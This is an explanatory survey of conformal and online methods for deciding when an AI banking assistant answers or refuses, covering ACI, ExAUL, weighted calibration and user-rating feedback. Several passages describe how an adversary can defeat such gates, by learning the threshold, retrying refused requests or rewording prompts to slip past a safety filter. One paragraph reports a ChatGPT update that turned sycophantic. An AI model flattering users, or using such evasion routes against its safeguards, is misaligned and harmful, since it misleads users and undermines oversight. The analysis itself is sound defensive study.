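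The forecast can help a great deal. In the winter of 2020–21, official four-week forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California came with intervals meant to contain the true count 80% of the time. Over one ten-week stretch, they contained it only twice. The PID version's intervals contained it seven times, because its second model learned from errors in other states. A bank with assistants in several countries might similarly raise its threshold when a misleading phrase started to spread in one of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues caution that such large gains are likely only when the main model has predictable faults.

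### Limits for each group of requests

The bank can protect users of "block card" by giving requests with that phrase their own level. If 40 of 1,000 requests contain it, the limit for that group is 5.5 errors (5% of 40, plus 3.5). With one level for everyone, the assistant could misread all 40.

However, each group gets its own error allowance, so with 20 groups the total limit for 1,000 requests rises from 53.5 errors to 120. A separate level for every customer would stop an adversary from locking out the others, but anyone able to open many accounts would get three errors from each.

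Groups may also overlap, as when a new customer types "block card" on a second attempt. Bastani and colleagues' online method handles overlapping groups with what they call multivalid guarantees. Coverage approaches the target within every group, and also among requests in that group with similar cut-offs. The second condition prevents the method from reaching the target by mixing full and empty sets. The shortfall shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of such requests, even if an adversary chooses them. In a test with 20 overlapping groups of trading days, the method reached the target in each group, but ACI did not.

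Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, propose a simpler extension of ACI. It keeps one number per group and sets the cut-off for a request by adding the numbers for all the groups the request belongs to. After each outcome, it adjusts only those numbers. In their experiments, it reached the target faster than Bastani and colleagues' method.

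Both methods need the true label for every request, including those the gate rejected. The system must also be able to recognise the groups before it answers, using features such as account type, attempt number or particular phrases. It cannot recognise what the customer really wants at that point, so the bank cannot set a separate limit on errors among customers who want a freeze. Somebody also has to list the groups, so a misleading phrase that nobody has noticed has no separate error limit.

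### Low regret is not enough

The no-regret algorithms that Farina and Perdomo used for stability do about as well as the best fixed rule, but they do not guarantee coverage. Ramalingam and colleagues give a counterexample with a target coverage of 50%. The true reading's misfit score alternates between 0.5 and 1, and the algorithm's cut-off alternates between 0.4 and 0.9. The cut-off is only 0.1 too low each time, whereas the best fixed cut-off would be off by 0.25 on average. The algorithm therefore has no regret, even though every one of its prediction sets excludes the true reading.

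*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) describes a cut-off that is always slightly too high but gets closer to the true score over time. Its average regret approaches zero, yet its prediction sets contain the truth 100% of the time, whatever the target coverage. A gate with such a cut-off could reject requests needlessly.

Swap regret, a stricter standard, restores the link between low regret and correct coverage. It compares each cut-off the algorithm used with the best alternative for the rounds in which it was used. In the counterexample, 0.5 would have been better whenever the algorithm chose 0.4, so its swap regret is high. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that low swap regret and correct coverage at each cut-off imply each other, provided the scores aren't concentrated at single values. Another option is to design the loss so that low ordinary regret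 is enough to ensure correct coverage. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) does this for a system that receives only partial feedback.

The choice of standard matters because, as *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) argues, neither long-run coverage nor the usual forms of regret ensure reliable coverage at any one time.

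### Giving recent requests more weight

Weighted calibration does make a statement about the next request, but its guarantee weakens as requests shift. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, give each calibration request a weight between 0 and 1, usually higher for recent ones. They then apply the usual rule to the weighted error count. For the joint error rate, the guarantee is

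$$P(\text{accepted and wrong})\ \le\ \alpha+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\,\mathrm{TV}(Z,Z^{i}).$$

Here w̃ᵢ is the weight of request *i* divided by one more than the total weight. Z is the sequence of calibration requests followed by the new one, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with request *i* and the new one swapped. If the requests are exchangeable, swapping doesn't change the sequence's distribution, so the total variation distance (TV) is zero and the usual guarantee holds.

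Suppose requests are independent and their distribution drifts by at most 0.01 percentage points per request. With 999 equally weighted calibration requests, the penalty can reach about 10 points, so a 5% target guarantees only that the error rate is at most about 15%. If each request gets 0.99 times the weight of the one after it, the penalty is at most about 2 points, and the guaranteed limit falls to about 7%. But the weights then add up to only 99, so the bank is in effect calibrating on about 100 requests, and the rule allows a weighted total of only 4 errors. Farinhas and colleagues describe the choice of weights as a balance between the drift penalty and the loss of effective calibration data.

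The penalty is hardest to control when users learn. A phrase learned from a refusal would rarely appear before that refusal, so the distance for that pair may be close to 1. An adversary who studies past replies has the same effect. The guarantee can then become vacuous, but ACI's long-run limit still holds.

The bank can combine the two methods, because ACI's proof holds for any rule that turns a level into a threshold, as long as level zero rejects everything. Weighted calibration could set the threshold using recent requests, and ACI could adjust the level when that threshold proved too lenient.

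## Learning the threshold from user ratings, with an adversary in the stream

Staff cannot check every answer a busy assistant gives, so a bank might ask its customers to rate them with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But a customer can rate an answer only if she gets one. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (2017) used this example. Its assistant either answers and risks being wrong, or replies that it does not understand, which prolongs the conversation while the user rephrases. The paper assumes that the system learns the right label whenever it answers. A thumbs-down provides less information, because it doesn't show what the customer meant.

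Lee and colleagues designed ExAUL, the method in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, for ratings of this kind. It learns a threshold while the system runs and guarantees a limit on the selective error rate, which ACI cannot do from accepted requests alone. The guarantee holds even when an adversary picks each request after studying the gate's earlier decisions.

### Thresholds as arms of a bandit

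In a bandit problem, a gambler chooses among slot machines, or arms, and sees only the payout of the one she plays. ExAUL treats each candidate threshold as an arm. For every request, it draws a threshold at random, applies it, and records a loss. It then becomes less likely to draw thresholds with high losses. The loss depends on the target error rate α and a weight λ.

| Result | Loss | Loss if λ is very large |
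|---|---|---|
| Accepted and right | 0 | 0 |
| Refused | (1 + λα)/(1 + λ) | α |
| Accepted and wrong | λ/(1 + λ) | 1 |

Lee and colleagues set λ to √T, where T is the number of requests in the whole run. For 15,000 requests and a 10% target, the penalty is 0.107 for a refusal and 0.992 for an error, so the last column is a good approximation.

Penalizing refusals also keeps the gate from closing permanently, which could happen with ACI if its level changed only after accepted requests. Each refusal slightly lowers the probability of the stricter thresholds, so the gate can reopen.

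The same penalties can make ExAUL refuse more requests than its error target requires. Accepting a request has a lower expected penalty than refusing it only if that request's own chance of error is below about α (exactly, α + 1/λ). Suppose 90% of requests score highly and have a 2% chance of being misread, while the other 10% score low and have a 20% chance. Accepting everything gives an error rate of 3.8%, which meets a 5% target. ExAUL would still learn to refuse the low-scoring requests, because their average penalty is 0.20 if answered and about 0.05 if refused.

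### One rating for many thresholds

In this example, ExAUL chooses among five thresholds (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), each with a probability of 20%. Scores are always below 1, so the assistant refuses every request when the threshold is 1. A customer who wants to freeze her card types "stop my card", and the assistant's best interpretation, that she wants to cancel it, scores 0.55. ExAUL draws 0.25, so the assistant cancels the card, and she clicks thumbs-down.

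An ordinary bandit algorithm would update only the threshold it drew. But the thresholds 0 and 0.5 would also have accepted this reading, and she would have given it the same rating. Lee and colleagues call the use of this extra information "feedback unlocking". The update has three steps:

1. ExAUL assigns a loss of about 1 to all three thresholds that would have accepted the reading.
2. It divides that loss by 0.6, the probability of drawing one of the three, plus a small constant γ. Dividing compensates for the times when a stricter draw would have hidden the error, and γ keeps the result from becoming huge when the probability is tiny. With γ = 0.1, the result is 1/0.7, or 1.43.
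3. It multiplies the weight of each of the three thresholds by exp(−1.43η), where η = 2γ = 0.2. That is a factor of 0.75. It then rescales all five weights so that they add up to 1.

The three lenient thresholds fall from 20% to 17.7% each, and the two strict ones rise to 23.5%.

If ExAUL had drawn 0.75, the assistant would have refused the request, and ExAUL could have updated without a rating. With a loss of 0.1 for a refusal, the probability of drawing each of the two strict thresholds would have fallen to 19.5%, and the probability of drawing each of the others would have risen to 20.3%. A thumbs-up changes nothing, because a right answer has no loss. ExAUL therefore loosens the gate only after refusals, whereas ACI loosens it after every request without an error.

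Unlocking matters most when there are many thresholds, and Lee and colleagues use 1,000 by default. Without unlocking, the main term in the bound on the algorithm's losses would be about 22 times as large. For a run of 15,000 requests, the guarantee would then hold even if every answer were wrong.

### From regret to selective error

Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best fixed threshold in hindsight. Low regret alone doesn't ensure the right error rate, but Lee and colleagues chose their loss so that it does. The argument is short if λ is very large. Suppose the gate accepts A of the T requests, and E of those are wrong. Its total loss is E + α(T − A). Refusing everything would cost αT, and the best fixed threshold costs no more than that. Therefore

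$$E+\alpha(T-A)\ \le\ \alpha T+\text{regret},\qquad\text{so}\qquad E\ \le\ \alpha A+\text{regret}.$$

For a finite λ, the limit on E grows by A/λ, and the regret counts 1 + 1/λ times. This conversion works for any learning algorithm. With ExAUL's own regret bound and H thresholds, it gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\frac{E-\alpha A}{T}\le\frac{A/T}{\sqrt T}+\Big(1+\frac1{\sqrt T}\Big)\left(4\sqrt{\frac{\ln H}{T}}+\Big(\frac1T+\frac1{\sqrt{T\ln H}}\Big)\ln\frac2\delta\right).$$

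For T = 15,000, H = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the right side is at most 0.107. This allows an excess of nearly 11 percentage points, as large as a 10% target. The excess is averaged over all requests, including refused ones. The selective rate counts only accepted requests, so its limit gets weaker as the gate refuses more.

| Share of requests accepted | Wrong answers allowed | Limit on selective error rate |
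|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,098 of 15,000 | 20.7% |
| 50% | 2,286 of 7,500 | 30.5% |
| 20% | 1,800 of 3,000 | 60.0% |
| 10% | All 1,500 | None |

The excess shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of requests, so reducing it to one percentage point would take about 1.7 million requests. The guarantee would be almost useless to a bank with a few thousand requests a month, though the method may do much better than its worst case.

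This allowance is also why ExAUL doesn't contradict Kotte's impossibility result, which concerns keeping the selective rate within the target at all times. ExAUL only guarantees a limit over the whole run, and that limit allows some excess.

### Error rates in the experiments

The revised version of the paper tests ExAUL with two language models, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, rates the answers in place of users, and it agreed with human judgements on 91.7% of about 4,300 responses. The table shows selective error rates, with a target of 20%, after 30,000 questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions.

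| Method | GPT-5.4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Bandit without unlocking | 24.6% | 34.4% |
| ExAUL | 18.1% | 19.9% |
| Learner that sees whether every answer was right | 16.6% | 17.2% |

In another test, GPT-5.4-mini played an adversary. It saw which past questions the gate had accepted and which answers were right, and it knew that the threshold adapted, but not how. At first it asked only hard questions. ExAUL responded by refusing more, which lowered the error rate. The adversary then combined hard questions on which GPT-5.4 was overconfident with easy ones on which it was underconfident. Over 15,000 questions, ExAUL kept the selective rate under its 20% target. Lee and colleagues describe this adversary as realistic, not worst-case. It also chose among existing questions and never reworded them, so the test doesn't show what happens when someone searches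 for a misleading wording.

A third test imitated ordinary use. One model asked GPT-5.4 up to ten questions about a passage of text, then moved on to another passage. With a 10% target, the selective rate fell steadily to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with 19% without abstention. This is far below the guarantee's limit, but the gate had still not met its target, even with perfectly regular feedback.

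Lee and colleagues also mixed Natural Questions with an easier set, TriviaQA, in streams of 60,000 questions with a 10% target. GPT-5.4's overall error rate was 7.0% when a fifth of the questions came from the harder set and 13.8% when four fifths did. The error rate within each set hardly depended on the mixture, staying at about 16–21% for the harder questions and 5–7% for the easier ones. A bank's customers who phrase their requests unusually could similarly face higher error rates than other customers.

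ExAUL can only choose a threshold, so it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones with the same score. The experiments measured confidence by how well five sampled answers agreed. On Natural Questions, 44.5% of GPT-5.4's answers got the highest possible score, and 14.8% of those were wrong. Every threshold except the one that refuses everything accepts all of these top-scoring answers. For target error rates below 14.8%, ExAUL therefore moved towards refusing everything, and the few answers it still gave had an error rate above the target.

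Changing the model in a live system would alter the confidence scores. Lee and colleagues simulated a similar change by switching to a different confidence score halfway through a run. With 30,000 questions, the error rate stayed fairly close to the target but sometimes exceeded it. With 180,000 questions, it was closer to the target.

### What the adversary may know

The guarantee assumes a "non-anticipating" adversary, who may know the algorithm and every earlier request, decision and rating, but must choose the current request without knowing the threshold that ExAUL will draw for it. The bank therefore has to draw each threshold unpredictably and keep it secret until the customer has sent the request. If the bank always used its best threshold so far, say 0.60, an adversary who had worked this out could submit a misleading request that scores 0.61 and then a clear one that scores 0.59,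 and the gate would make the wrong decision both times.

Keeping the threshold secret doesn't help against a wording that scores near the maximum, since almost every threshold accepts it. In a new run with 1,000 equally probable thresholds, T = 15,000 and a 10% target, someone would have to submit a misread request with such a score about 350 times before ExAUL refused it half the time, even with a thumbs-down after each error. The capped version of ACI closed its gate after three errors in a row. ExAUL reacts slowly because its step size has to suit the whole run, and its guarantee allows many more than 350 errors.

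Repeated attempts fit the model if each attempt counts as a new round. The adversary may choose its next request based on the gate's last refusal, so the model also covers a customer who rewords her request after being refused. If she stops once the gate accepts a request, each session contains at most one accepted answer. The selective rate is then the same whether the bank counts attempts or sessions, so retrying doesn't break the guarantee the way it did with a fixed calibration set.

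But if the bank draws a new threshold for each attempt, a customer can get a refused request accepted by repeating it. Suppose a misread request scores 0.55, and the bank has a 20% chance of drawing a threshold at or below 0.55. If that chance hardly changes between attempts, a customer who sends the same words five times has a 67% chance of getting them accepted. The bank could prevent this by keeping one threshold for the whole session. After a refusal, however, the customer would know that the threshold is above 0.55, so she would no longer be non-anticipating.

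Treating the whole session as one round would restore the assumption but rule out unlocking, because one session's result doesn't show how that session would have ended at another threshold, as in the "pause my card" example. The bank would need the ordinary bandit algorithm, with few thresholds and a lot of data.

ExAUL also uses the same set of probabilities for every request, so if second attempts produce more errors, it tightens the gate for first attempts too. Lee and colleagues suggest future work on contextual bandits, which take each request's circumstances into account.

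### Errors that nobody reports

All of this limits the error rate that users report. Let *s* be the true selective rate and *q* the share of accepted misunderstandings that nobody reports. The ratings then show an error rate of s(1 − q). If that is at most α,

$$s\ \le\ \frac{\alpha}{1-q}.$$

| Share of errors unreported | True rate if the ratings show 10% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 25% | 13.3% |
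| 50% | 20% |
| 75% | 40% |
| 90% | 100% |

The excess grows by the same factor. For a gate that accepts everything in a run of 15,000 requests, the 20.7% limit becomes 41% if users miss half of the errors (q = 50%). Mistaken complaints raise the measured rate. If users also report a share *r* of right answers as wrong, a measured rate *m* corresponds to a true rate of (m − r)/(1 − q − r). With m = 10%, q = 50% and r = 2%, the true rate is 16.7%.

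Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026) prove a similar result for the simpler online update in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*. Their bound on the gap between the error rate and its target includes the difference between the number of unreported errors and the number of false alarms, divided by the number of rounds. If users fail to report 50 errors in 1,000 requests and raise no false alarms, the bound grows by about 5 percentage points, and a longer run at the same rate doesn't reduce this. One of their remedies ignores reports that cannot be true, such as a complaint about a set that contained every possible label, but it doesn't detect ordinary errors that nobody reports.

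The formula is easy to apply if *q* is constant, but ExAUL may raise it. An unreported misreading has a loss of zero, just like a correct answer. Suppose the gate accepts 100 misreadings that customers notice and 100 that they don't. If the noticed misreadings tend to score lower, ExAUL might learn to refuse most of them, leaving 20 noticed and 90 unnoticed. The unreported share would rise from 50% to 82%, and a bank that had measured *q* before deployment would badly underestimate the true error rate.

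An adversary who benefits from a misunderstanding doesn't report it. For those requests *q* is 100%, so the guarantee sets no limit on how many get through.

Lee and colleagues tested wrong ratings by randomly recording 20% of the incorrect answers as correct. With a target error rate of 20%, ExAUL's true error rate rose from 18.1% to 19.5% for GPT-5.4 and from 19.9% to 22.3% for Llama. Both increased rates are below the 25% that the formula allows. But the researchers chose the mislabeled answers at random rather than concentrating them among errors that are hard to notice, and they didn't test rates above 20%. When they simulated false complaints by recording 20% of GPT-5.4's correct answers as wrong, its error rate rose to 22.4%.

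Most users don't rate answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a chat tool for software developers, for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. If a bank's users rated answers as rarely and the bank treated silence as success, as Amazon did, *q* would be over 99% and a 10% target would be meaningless. If the bank learned only from rated answers, it would need about 2.5 million answers to collect 15,000 ratings, and the people who rate may not resemble those who don't.

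A rating can also measure something other than correctness. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 ChatGPT update that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional training signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others, which had each looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model sycophantic. ExAUL adjusts only a threshold, so it doesn't teach the assistant to flatter users, but it would still count a wrong answer as a success if the answer pleased the user.

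### Audits and late outcomes

A bank can estimate *q* by checking a random sample of the answers that nobody reported. Suppose the assistant gives 10,000 answers and customers report 500 as wrong. Staff check 1,000 of the other 9,500 and find 50 errors, which suggests about 475 unreported errors. That puts *q*, the share of errors that go unreported, at about 49%, and the true error rate at about 9.75% rather than 5%. Sampling error alone leaves *q* between about 41% and 55%. To keep the true error rate at or below 10%, the bank could set ExAUL's target to 10% × (1 − *q*), which is 4.5% if it cautiously takes *q* as 55%. The bank would have to repeat the audit as ExAUL and the customers adapt.

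Letting ExAUL learn directly from the audits would be safer. Before each decision, the bank could select the request for learning with a probability of 5%. If the gate accepts a selected request, staff check the answer. ExAUL ignores requests that aren't selected. Because the selection doesn't depend on anything the customer does, the selected requests are a fair sample, and an adversary gains nothing by staying silent. Learning would take longer, since getting 15,000 selected requests requires about 300,000 in total.

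*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* uses no ratings. On randomly chosen requests, its method gets the true label instead of making a prediction, much as a bank might pass some customers to a human who finds out what they want. Over T requests, it does this for a share of about 1/T^(1/3). With 32 candidate thresholds and 15,000 requests, that share is about 4%, and average coverage could be up to 19 percentage points below the chosen level. With a million requests, the share falls to 1% and the maximum shortfall to under 5 points.

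The researchers tested this method on a classifier that sorts prompts into safe ones and 13 kinds of risk. They trained the classifier on plainly worded prompts, and its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on prompts reworded to get past a safety filter. The method used about 5% of the labels, yet its coverage stayed above the guaranteed level. At similar coverage, its prediction sets were slightly larger than those of ACI, which used every label. The guarantee assumes that the adversary fixes all the requests in advance, so unlike ExAUL's guarantee, it doesn't cover people who reword a request because the gate refused it.

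Checking refused requests also helps. Kotte's monitor stayed within its target by using the outcomes of all inputs, and it still accepted 65–97% of inputs where the target was achievable.

Staff may not be able to tell from a transcript whether "stop my card" meant a freeze. A later complaint or request for a new card could settle it, but that evidence takes time to arrive. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) includes data from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, where the outcome arrives 15 days after the bureau forwards a complaint to the company, or 60 days if the company doesn't respond on time. With a 15-day delay, an assistant handling 1,000 requests a day would make 15,000 decisions before the first outcome arrived. According to the paper, an online method can overshoot when outcomes are delayed, because it issues several predictions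 before the effect of an adjustment is known.

ExAUL's guarantee assumes that ratings arrive immediately. To learn from late outcomes, a bank would have to store each accepted request's score and the probability of accepting it, then update when the evidence arrives. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) studies systems that can track only a limited number of predictions and must choose which to follow and for how long. That choice also affects *q*. If a bank closes each case after a week and records it as a success, an error that a customer complains about on day 15 counts as unreported.

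### Learning from a choice of intents

An assistant can get better information by offering a list. If it shows a customer a prediction set containing "freeze" and "cancel" and she picks one, the bank learns what she meant. If neither is right, the bank learns only that the set missed her meaning. In *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024) study this kind of feedback, which reveals the true label only if the set contains it. Their example is document search, where a user can point to the right document only if the system has retrieved it. They prove that their method's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average shortfall per round against the best conformal predictor shrinks toward zero.

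According to *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, however, their coverage guarantee holds only for independent draws from one distribution. Customers who learn from refusals violate that assumption. Like ExAUL, the paper's own method allows for an adversary who reacts to earlier decisions, and it uses a similar form of unlocking. When the customer picks an intent, the system can calculate whether the set at any other threshold would have included it. When she picks none, every smaller set would also have missed her intent. In experiments, the method performed about as well as Bastani and colleagues' online method, which receives every label.

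A customer may also reveal only that the list contained what she wanted, for instance by clicking "yes, it's one of these". *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ACI-like update still works when it receives only this feedback and the cost of each list. For any sequence of requests, the long-run success rate approaches its target. If requests are independent draws from one distribution, the average cost also approaches the lowest possible. The method needs one option that always succeeds, such as listing every intent, and one that always fails, so it suits a menu better than a gate that acts without asking.

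These methods control how often a list contains the right intent. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) applies to a gate that acts on a single reading. It bounds the error rate among accepted answers at every moment of a run simultaneously, which is more useful to a bank that doesn't know in advance when it will stop. The bound's margin shrinks as the gate accepts more answers. But the operator has to set a budget for how much the error rate may drift, and the bound fails if the real drift is larger. An adversary who finds a new misleading wording could quickly push the drift past that budget.
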